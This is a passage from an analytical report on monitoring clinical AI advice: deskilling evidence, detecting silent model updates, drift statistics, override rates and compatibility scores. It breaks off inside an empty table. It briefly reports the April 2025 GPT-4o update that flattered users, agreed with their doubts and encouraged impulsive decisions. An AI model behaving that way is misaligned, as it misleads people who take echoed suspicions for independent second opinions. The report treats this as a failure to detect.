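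A single c may also be too coarse because readers may respond differently to "clear" and "suspicious" flags. Elder et al. (2022), in *Knowing When to Pass*, had people decide whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, with advice from either a more reliable or a less reliable AI system. People with the more reliable system were more likely to follow advice not to bet, but no more likely to follow advice to bet. These rates include good advice as well as bad, and betting on basketball is very different from reading scans, so they don't give a value for c. They are a good reason to measure c separately for the two kinds of flag. If readers respond to a better version mainly by accepting more "clear" flags, a rise in missed disease could go unnoticed while the rate of false alarms stays steady.

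Even a test with real readers can mislead if analysts look only at the overall result. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer support. They warn that common ways of assessing such aids may miss cases where the aid makes decisions worse.

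### Skill without the software

The formula has no term for the reader's unaided error rate, but her skill affects c, because she can override a wrong flag only if she sees what the software got wrong. When the software is out of service, her unaided error rate is the whole HEP. A hospital that has a figure for unaided reading probably measured it before installing the software.

That figure may not last. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that began using AI polyp detection in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Once the centres had introduced the AI, the equipment switched it on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with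 it on some days and without it on others.

The team compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, on days without AI. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

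Nobody knows how many of these patients had adenomas, so the detection rate does not give an error rate. A lower detection rate may mean that the doctors missed more adenomas or that fewer patients had them.

Workload is the most serious rival explanation for the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that tiredness or shorter appointments could explain the drop. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their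 habits.

The later group of patients also had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and was slightly younger, which has the opposite effect. Adjustment can account only for recorded differences, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, which can greatly affect what they find. The review *Augmentation or erosion* also raises seasonal variation. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, since the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 points. If that centre's autumn rate was unusually high by chance, it would have dropped anyway.

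Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more went from 28.3% before AI to 27.2% after its removal for the six experienced doctors, and from 31.9% to 36.3% for the seven less experienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant. The interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss.

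Taishi Okumura's team followed 53 endoscopists for three years at one Japanese centre. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors with high detection rates kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes this result but notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

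The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after the AI is gone. Nobody has tested that directly, and in a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and two co-authors call it "hypothesis-generating". This evidence doesn't justify raising an unaided HEP by a fixed factor. But a hospital whose software occasionally fails is closer to the Polish case, because its readers go on using the software between failures. An analyst there therefore shouldn't assume that an unaided HEP from before the software was introduced still holds.

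Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators. They see the Polish result as skill reallocation, in which doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and focus more on other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only where institutions fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong.

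Whether the software seems to help can depend on when the unaided rate was measured. In the Polish centres, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%. That was 2.9 points higher than the same doctors' rate without AI in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than their rate before the AI arrived, although chance could explain the 3.1-point difference.

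## Detecting a change in the advice

An analyst can't revise an HEP for a change she doesn't know about. She may learn of a change from the vendor's announcement, from readers of the advice who notice it, or from her own tests and records. Each of these sources has failed at some point, sometimes for weeks.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the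 reversal followed widespread complaints.

In OpenAI's tests before release, the update did well on standard sets of test questions, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no formal test measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. Flattery matters for advice because a doctor who types in her own suspicion may get it back as what looks like a second opinion. OpenAI made no proactive announcement because it expected the change to be subtle. Complaints arrived fast because about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A hospital with nine readers can't expect complaints to reveal a problem that quickly.

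Having many users helps less in detecting a fault that affects only some of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces worse answers from the company's Claude models to three infrastructure faults. From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The other two faults began in late August and disrupted the step in which a model picks its next word. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

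Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. It deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Throughout that month, a customer could have correctly recorded the model as Sonnet 4 and still received worse advice on some requests.

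In 2026 Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, its programming assistant, this time caused by the product built around the model. LeadDev lists three changes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, from high to medium. On 26 March a bug made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning mid-session. On 16 April a new instruction limited it to 25 words between tool uses. Users complained for six weeks, and the problems they reported varied so much that no single cause stood out, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic had resolved all three by 20 April, almost seven weeks after the first change. The API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, worked normally throughout, so a customer who tested the model that way would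 have found nothing wrong.

In breast screening, an upgrade to other equipment had a much larger effect. Researchers in Scotland ran a commercial AI product on three years of stored mammograms, about 56,000 screens, from a service with five X-ray machines of the same model. The service had upgraded the software on four of the machines at different times during those years. The AI product stayed the same, but the share of women it would have recalled for further tests roughly tripled, from monthly rates of 8.3% to 13.2% on the old machine software to 23.8% to 38.6% on the new. The first human reader's recall rate hardly changed, so the service had no reason to suspect a problem. The researchers found the jumps by looking at recall over time for each machine, then traced them to the upgrade using information stored with each image. They published in 2023, four years after the last mammogram.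 The AI product had not been used in these women's care, so the jumps did no harm.

A research team found a comparable problem at two London services after about two weeks, because it had planned to look for one. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team ran Google's mammography system alongside the normal service in 2023, without letting it influence care. The team had set the system's threshold using mammograms from 2016. At the first review, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team changed the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

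### Changed behaviour and lost ability

The best-known early evidence of a change in a deployed chatbot model comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same questions. When the task was to decide whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Many people took the fall as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

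In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed with the study. They separated a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so "yes" was always the right answer. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always answered "composite", and neither was really checking for divisors. They also objected to the coding test, which marked the newer GPT-4 down for adding text around its programs, though nobody had checked whether the programs were correct.

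The 84.0% and 51.1% come from a later version of the study, with 500 primes and 500 composites, in which GPT-4's accuracy still fell. The two groups probably got different results because they chose their composites differently. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or had another obvious factor, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30. The March model may have been able to identify only the easy composites.

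The distinction matters less for an analyst maintaining an HEP than it did in that argument. If readers go on using the software in the same way and its answers get worse, advice accuracy has fallen, even if the model could do better with a different prompt. The criticism is more useful as a warning about test sets. If a hospital tested its software only on scans that show disease, a vendor could lower the threshold for flagging a scan and appear to have greatly improved the software, because the test would include no healthy scans that it could wrongly flag.

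### Pinned versions and supplier notices

The hospital can try to prevent the change by pinning, which means staying on one named version until it chooses to move. Pinning works best when the software runs on the hospital's own machines.

Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models under unchanged names, so the name of a model on a vendor's servers may not identify a fixed version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that tests of GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through the same interface gave dramatically different results in mid-August and early October. Because the second round of tests revealed the change, the paper goes too far in concluding that testing models for safety and policy purposes is "practically for naught". Still, test results need dates, and the tests need repeating.

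Pinning also doesn't control anything around the model. It would not have prevented Anthropic's server faults in 2025 or helped with the X-ray software in Scotland. Pinned versions are also withdrawn eventually. In 2023 OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that commercial mammography products get regular updates too.

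A supplier notice gives the analyst a date, and sometimes a reason, without any work on her part. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the lack of release notes might be a bigger story than any decline in GPT-4 (Willison, 2023). But a vendor can only announce changes it knows about and considers important, even where a rule or contract requires it to report them. OpenAI thought its April update too subtle to announce, and Anthropic didn't know about its server faults when they began. The notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September listed Sonnet 4 as affected from 5 August to 4 September, so customers got the dates after the fix. Anthropic added another model to the list on 12 September, according to its *Model output quality* (2025).

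### Rerunning a fixed set of cases

The hospital can also keep a set of scans with known answers and run them through the software every week or month. If unchanged software always gives the same scan the same score, a single different score proves that something has changed. The analyst needs statistics only to decide whether accuracy has fallen.

Chatbots are harder to test this way because they can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan therefore recommends a null test, which compares two samples of answers from one unchanged model. Any difference between the samples is noise, and an update counts as a change only if it produces a larger difference. Chen and colleagues measured something similar. Kaplan reports that, with the version unchanged, one model gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions and the other to 7.0%.

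Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, gives an idea of what one outsider can detect. For 30 days from 13 September 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations, twice a day, to score the same 40 presidential actions and 15 proposed reforms. He measured noise by comparing the two runs from each day. For the Claude and Gemini chatbots, scores for the presidential actions differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points between same-day runs, on a scale from −5 to +5.

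Against that background, Vasilyev found three changes in the services that left little or no trace in the interface. One Claude model's stated knowledge cutoff was later than usual on six days, and its scores shifted on the same days. Mistral's scores changed along with its chat interface mid-month and stayed changed. Another Claude model became noticeably more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came out. Vasilyev's questions have no agreed right answers, so he could show that the judgments had changed but not whether they had got better or worse.

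He also shuffled the questions each day, and scores differed more between consecutive days than within a day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for the actions. He attributes most of this to the new question order. An analyst who changes anything in her test between runs, even the order of the questions, may mistake the effect of that change for a model update.

A hospital can compare old and new answers even without knowing the right ones. Chen and colleagues call the share of answers that differ "mismatch". When they asked how many "happy numbers" (a type of number defined by a sum of squares) lay in a given range, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers and 77.2% of GPT-3.5's changed between March and June. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, but GPT-3.5's rose from 30.6% to 48.2%. Mismatch can therefore alert a hospital that the answers have changed, but it can't show whether they have got better or worse.

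The test also has to match the way people use the software. Kaplan trained small open models on medical advice, some of it harmful. One model could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan made these changes on purpose, and an ordinary update is unlikely to be as bad. But Anthropic has changed reasoning effort in Claude Code, so a hospital should run its test cases with the same settings and interface that its readers use.

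A fixed test set can also become contaminated, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list among the hard problems in testing language models. If the test cases get into the training data, the model can do well on them without having improved, so the hospital should keep the answers away from the vendor. An overall score can hide a change in one part of the test, as Kaplan found when harmful training affected only some kinds of behaviour. The score may even hold steady or rise while the errors move to other scans.

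### How many cases it takes

Suppose version 1 is right on 95% of scans and the analyst wants to know if version 2 is right on only 90%. She tests each version on its own random sample of n scans. The usual formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which nothing has changed (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size (the power). The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 scans per version. In samples of that size, version 1 would make about 22 mistakes and version 2 about 43. With only 100 scans each, they would make about 5 and 10, a gap that chance could easily produce.

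Smaller falls need far more scans. The last column shows how long the hospital takes to read that many, at 10,000 scans a year.

| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Scans per version | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 140 | 5 days |
| 90% | 430 | 16 days |
| 92% | 1,060 | almost 6 weeks |
| 94% | 8,150 | 10 months |

The first of Anthropic's 2025 faults initially affected 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4. Even if all of those requests had produced wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen by no more than 0.8 percentage points. Detecting a drop of that size from 95% accuracy would take about 12,500 cases per version.

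The analyst needs fewer scans if she runs both versions on the same ones, because both are then tested on the same mix of easy and hard scans. If version 2 gets 6 scans in 100 wrong that version 1 got right, and corrects 1 in 100, accuracy again falls from 95% to 90%, but about 220 scans are enough to detect the drop. She needs version 1's answers for this comparison, which is a good reason to save them before any update arrives.

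She needs more scans if she cares about missed disease in particular. To detect a drop from 95% to 90% in the share of diseased scans the software catches, she needs about 430 diseased scans per version. Where 7% of scans show disease, that means about 6,100 scans, or more than seven months of the hospital's work. Screening takes even more scans. Kelly and colleagues had 73 cancers among 9,266 women, and at that rate 430 cancers would take about 55,000 women. They also saw a lot of variation from week to week, which makes drift hard to detect. A test set from the archive can include as many diseased scans as the hospital has, so it is much better for detecting such a drop than monitoring new patients.

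With 80% power, the test misses a real five-point fall one time in five. If the analyst tests 430 scans per version and finds 22 mistakes with the old version and 30 with the new, the difference is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 5.0, so she can't report that accuracy is unchanged. Kaplan's method requires this kind of bound on how large a change the test could have missed.

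If she repeats the test every month at the 5% level and nothing has changed, she has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests are independent. Repeating the test on fresh scans before acting on a positive result would catch most of these false alarms.

### Why a fixed set cannot reveal distribution shift

A fixed test set contains the same scans each time, so an unchanged model gets the same score on it even when the clinic's patients or equipment have changed.

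Suppose the software is right on 96% of scans from a hospital's old scanner and 86% of scans from a new one. When the hospital built its test set, 90% of scans came from the old scanner, so the test accuracy is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 86% = 95%. The hospital then starts using the new scanner for 60% of scans, and accuracy on actual patients falls to 0.4 × 96% + 0.6 × 86% = 90%. The software will keep scoring 95% on the original test set.

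Adding scans to the fixed set would give a more precise estimate of accuracy on old cases, but not of accuracy on current ones. If the hospital replaced the old scans with recent ones, a fall in the score could come from the model or from the patients. It is better to keep both sets. A fall in accuracy on the old set means the model or something around it has changed, while a fall only on the recent set means the cases have changed. The recent set takes more work because someone has to establish the right answers, and for scans reported clear those may not be known for a year or more.

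### Drift statistics on inputs and outputs

While waiting for the correct answers, the analyst can monitor the software's inputs and outputs. Inputs include patients' ages and the scanner's make and software version. In Scotland, the version number stored with each image was enough to explain the jumps in recall.

The population stability index is a common statistic for comparing inputs. For each category, with old share p and new share q, the analyst calculates (q − p) × ln(q/p), where ln is the natural logarithm, and adds up the results. For the two scanners, whose shares went from 90% and 10% to 40% and 60%, the index is 0.405 + 0.896, or about 1.30. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The index doesn't show whether the shift matters, since it would be just as high if the software were equally accurate on both scanners. It also can't detect a silent update,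 which changes the software but not the patients, so the index would be zero.

The simplest output statistic is the share of scans that the software flags as suspicious. In the earlier example, the software flags 90% of diseased scans and 5% of healthy ones. If the share of patients with disease falls from 7% to 2%, the software's accuracy stays at about 95%, but its flag rate falls from 11% to 6.7%. About 700 scans from before the change and 700 from after are enough to detect this fall, even without the correct diagnoses. That is less than four weeks' work. About 60 scans from before an upgrade and 60 from after would have been enough to detect the tripling in Scotland.

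Output statistics such as the flag rate don't reveal changes that cancel out. Out of 1,000 scans, 70 of them diseased, this software would normally flag 63 diseased scans and about 47 healthy ones. If an update made it miss 21 more diseased scans and flag 21 more healthy ones, the flag rate would stay the same, but the number of diseased scans it missed would rise from 7 to 28.

Kelly and colleagues also found the reverse. Their accuracy measure, how well the system ranked women with cancer above women without, stayed at 0.98 out of 1 between the old data and the new, but the old threshold was now in the wrong place. A hospital that monitored only that measure would have missed a recall rate more than twice that of its human readers.

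The readers' own rate can help explain a change in the software's. In Scotland the readers' recall rate stayed about the same while the software's tripled, so the images had changed in a way that affected the software but not people. In London the shift in the data affected both readers and software. This comparison works only if the readers haven't seen the software's output. If they work from its flags, as at the hospital, bad flags can change both rates.

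### Override rates as a signal

The hospital can also calculate the override rate from its records every day. With two possible answers, the rate is the share of scans with a wrong flag that the reader rejects plus the share with a right flag that she rejects. If a is advice accuracy, c the wrong-advice acceptance rate and r the right-advice error rate, then:

Override rate = (1 − a)(1 − c) + ar

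For version 1 of the hospital's software, with a = 0.90, c = 0.30 and r = 0.02, the override rate is 0.070 + 0.018 = 8.8%. If accuracy fell to 85% and the readers behaved as before, the override rate would rise to 12.2%. The analyst would need about 1,270 scans from each period, or roughly six and a half weeks, to be confident of the difference.

But the readers may not recognise the new mistakes. If accuracy falls to 85% and c rises to 0.55, the override rate falls slightly to 8.5%, while the error rate rises from 4.8% to about 10%. The override rate doesn't include the mistakes that readers miss, which raise the HEP, so a steady override rate is weak evidence that the advice is as good as it was.

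The override rate can also change when the advice hasn't. New staff may override more often and tired readers less often. Readers who are learning to trust the software will override less month by month, which looks the same in the records as an improvement in the software. Calculating separate rates for each reader and each kind of scan helps a little, because an update should affect all readers at about the same time, while a new colleague changes only her own rate.

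The override count leaves out readers' reasons, which a hospital could collect by adding a short comment box to the override screen. If three readers wrote in the same week that the software keeps flagging old scars, the analyst would have something to investigate long before she had 430 scans. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic planned more sensitive evaluations that run continuously on its live systems, but it still asked users to report specific changes because those reports had helped isolate the causes.

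## Checking whether an update moves the model's errors

Once the analyst knows that version 2 has replaced version 1, she can compare their accuracy. She also needs to know whether both versions make mistakes on the same scans, because readers have learned roughly where version 1 goes wrong.

### The compatibility score

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a shorter account of their research on updates, define the compatibility score (C) as:

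C = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

Suppose the analyst runs both versions on the same 1,000 scans with known answers. Version 1 is right on 900 and version 2 on 950, and 40 of version 2's 50 mistakes are on scans that version 1 got right.

| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Version 1 wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
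| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The score is 860/900, or 0.96. An accuracy report would give only the totals of 900 and 950 correct. Those totals would be the same if all 50 of version 2's mistakes were on scans that version 1 also got wrong, but the score would then be 1.

A score of 0.96 sounds high, but it isn't. Version 2 makes only 50 mistakes, so the score can't fall below 850/900, or 0.944. If the two versions' mistakes had nothing to do with each other, version 2 would be right on 95% of the scans version 1 got right, just as it is on scans in general, and the score would be 0.95. The analyst should therefore compare the score with the new model's accuracy as well as with 1. Here the two are so close that version 2's mistakes are almost unrelated to version 1's. (With 40 new errors in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the score runs from about 0.94 to 0.97, so she can't rule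 out that they are completely unrelated.)

The score also gives every new error the same weight. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) describes a doctor who relies on a diagnosis model mostly for her older patients. An update raises the model's accuracy from 95% to 98% but adds mistakes on older patients without her knowing. In 1,000 patients, the new model makes 20 mistakes. Even if all 20 were new, the score would be 930/950, or 0.98, which is better than the hospital's. The doctor could still do worse than before, because the new mistakes are on patients whose diagnoses she has stopped checking.

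Bansal and colleagues call an update "locally compatible" with a user if the new model is right on every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. A hospital can't directly observe when the people reading its scans trust the software, but it can calculate the compatibility score separately for the kinds of scan on which they almost never override it. A new error on one of those scans is more likely to go uncaught than one on a scan that everybody checks.

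### A game with an updated assistant

Bansal and colleagues studied how an incompatible update affects people by recruiting workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks. The workers played a game of sorting boxes as defective or not, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. In each round, a player could accept Marvin's label or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

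The researchers generated the right answers at random, so nobody could get better at judging boxes. Players could learn only when to trust Marvin, which failed on boxes with a certain combination of features, such as blue squares. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. A player who always accepted its answers would break even on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. A player who knew exactly where Marvin failed would accept its answers on the other 80% of boxes and earn an average of 3.2 cents a round. Earnings therefore measured how well a player had learned Marvin's mistakes.

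After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update made Marvin 85% accurate. The players were in three groups:

- For one group, Marvin's mistakes stayed within the same type of box.
- For the compatible group, the type became narrower, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares. Every box that had been safe to accept was still safe.
- For the incompatible group, Marvin began to fail on boxes it used to get right.

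Players with the compatible update did better than they would have without it. Players with the incompatible update did worse than they would have with no update, although their Marvin was five points more accurate than the old one. Bansal and colleagues don't discuss the compatible group separately, but its players had no new type of mistake to learn.

The incompatible update could cost a player most of her earnings. Suppose she has learned the old pattern perfectly, and all of Marvin's new mistakes fall on boxes she trusts. In 100 rounds she accepts 80 labels, of which 65 are now right and 15 wrong, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, down from 320 before the update. She also still chooses "compute" for the 20 boxes that Marvin now gets right. If she ignored what she had learned and accepted every label, she would earn 100 cents. In the terms used for the hospital, her wrong-advice acceptance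 rate (c) has gone from 0 to 1.

This loss is temporary. In the game, performance settled, dropped after the update, and settled again as players learned the new pattern. Hatherley argues that people take longer to relearn when they can't tell what an update changed, and that some may accept the new version's output because they assume the latest model is better.

Some differences between the game and hospital work suggest that an update would disrupt hospital readers more than it did the players, and others suggest less. Players found out after every round whether Marvin had been right, whereas readers wait three weeks for a biopsy and may never hear about a missed tumour, so their disruption could last much longer. But a reader can look at the scan and notice that the flag is wrong, while a player had only Marvin's record to go on. Marvin's mistakes also followed a rule with two or three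 features, which a person can learn in 75 rounds. Readers probably have a much vaguer idea of where version 1 fails, and so have less to unlearn. Finally, the players were crowd workers earning cents on an invented task, with no professional training to rely on.

### Retraining on more data

Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates on real data to see whether ordinary retraining is compatible. The models predicted whether a convicted person would reoffend, a borrower would fail to repay or a hospital patient would die. For each task, the researchers trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They did this with both logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a small neural network.

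Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who had the event than to a randomly chosen person who didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Prediction | Old model | New model | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
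| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every new model ranked people better than the old one but also introduced many new errors. In the worst case, the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. The size of the improvement doesn't predict the score. The neural network improved by about the same amount on reoffending as on deaths, but it scored 0.53 on reoffending and 0.76 on deaths.

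The often-quoted 0.40 can't carry over to a good product. The lowest possible score for two models is (old accuracy + new accuracy − 1) / old accuracy. If the models are equally accurate, they can score 0.40 only if each is right on at most 62.5% of cases. Two models that are each right on 90% of cases can't score below about 0.89. A first model trained on 200 examples is close to a rough draft, and no vendor would go from 200 to 5,000 examples between two releases of a medical product.

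The simulations are better evidence about the cause of new errors. The usual training objective rewards the new model for fitting the data and takes no account of what the old model got right, so compatibility comes about only by accident. (Bansal and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for new errors, at some cost in accuracy.)

### When only the explanation changes

An update can also change the reasons given for the recommendations but not the recommendations. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) reports two experiments on how people react to this.

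The first experiment was about mushrooms, which most people know little about. Participants judged whether each of 30 mushrooms was poisonous. For each one, they guessed, saw the model's prediction and the two features that had influenced it most, and then gave a final answer. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced that the model was updating and made everyone wait for it to finish.

After the update, one group saw explanations that matched what the old model would have highlighted. A second group's explanations shared 60% of their highlighted features with the old model's on average, and a third group's shared 10%. The researchers chose the last 15 mushrooms so that the old model and all three new ones made the same prediction on each, which made the compatibility score on those mushrooms 1.

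The second experiment used loans, where people have some idea of what makes a borrower risky. The update brought the explanations closer to common sense for some participants and moved them further away for others.

In both experiments people noticed that the explanations had changed. Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the change affected how often people's final answers matched the model's. In the loan experiment, people said they trusted the model more when its explanations became more consistent with what they already believed, and less when they became less consistent. Part of this effect came through people's impression that the model had become more or less accurate, although they had no information about its accuracy.

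If the hospital asked its readers how much they trust version 2 and their ratings had dropped, an analyst couldn't conclude from the questionnaire alone that they were overriding more flags.

The lack of a reliable effect doesn't prove there was none, especially with only 15 tasks after an update. The measure also includes cases where people agreed with the advice without being influenced by it. All three mushroom groups heard about the update, so comparing them can't show the announcement's own effect.

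### Do people notice the change?

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) comes closest to a follow-up of the game with a more realistic task and an unannounced change. Participants tried to identify people in historical photographs by looking through matches that a face recognition model had found. Each participant did eight searches, and for each one the researchers randomly used either a Microsoft model from 2017 or one from 2021, without telling anyone which. They also asked ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such photographs, to keep a diary for two weeks while switching between the two models themselves.

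People had difficulty noticing that the model had changed, but the change affected how they worked and how well they did. The regular users developed conflicting theories about how the two models differed. The models returned lists of possible matches, so the study doesn't give a value for c. Its findings do make it seem less likely that readers would notice a silent update and start checking more carefully, which is the most obvious way the problem could correct itself.

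### New errors in large language models

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares old and new versions of five fairly small, downloadable language models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. It measures the "negative flip rate", the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one gets wrong, which is 1 − C. For instance, one updated model changed its answer for the loudest animal on Earth from the blue whale, which the test counts as right, to the howler monkey.

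The rates ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%, so the compatibility scores ranged from 0.97 to 0.45. On a broad multiple-choice test, four of the five updates improved accuracy, by up to 14.2 points, but all five gave wrong answers to between 25% and 29% of the questions that the old version had answered correctly. The 55.2% rate comes from a Mistral update that improved accuracy by 1.8 points on a hard mathematics test. The old version had solved only 449 of the 5,000 problems, so this is again a low score between two weak models.

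The update most like the hospital's was from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on school mathematics. The old version solved about 91% of the problems and the new one about 94%. The compatibility score was 0.97, clearly above the 0.94 expected if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. The new version made about 80 mistakes, 31 of them on problems the old version had solved, so about 40% of its mistakes were new, compared with 80% in the hospital example.

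Sheng and Lu also asked whether new errors fall on cases where the old model was already unsure. On the multiple-choice test they mostly did. On one of the two programming tests, the old model's confidence was little better than chance at predicting which problems the new model would get wrong, so people who rely on the model for programming will see some new errors on problems it used to solve with confidence. The new model's confidence helped identify new errors on the multiple-choice test, but only when the researchers already knew which answers the old model had got right. It was much less useful without that information, so an analyst still needs cases with known answers.

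Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an unchanged chatbot always gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and gets the other 200 right half the time. It averages 900 right answers per run, but only 850 questions are right on both of two runs, on average. Its compatibility score with itself is therefore 850/900, or 0.94, which is lower than the hospital's score after a real update. Sheng and Lu avoided this problem by using a setting that makes answers repeatable, but ordinary chatbot products usually don't use it. For a chatbot, the baseline should therefore be the old version's score with itself, as in Kaplan's null test.

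A more thorough remedy is to ask every question many times. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts a test from clinical psychology that checks whether a patient's change is larger than the measurement error. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites results for small open models in which comparing single answers missed 42% of the questions where the model had really changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those where it hadn't.

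Xu and Wu asked three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. The table shows their results for the two successive updates.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
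|---|---|---|---|---|
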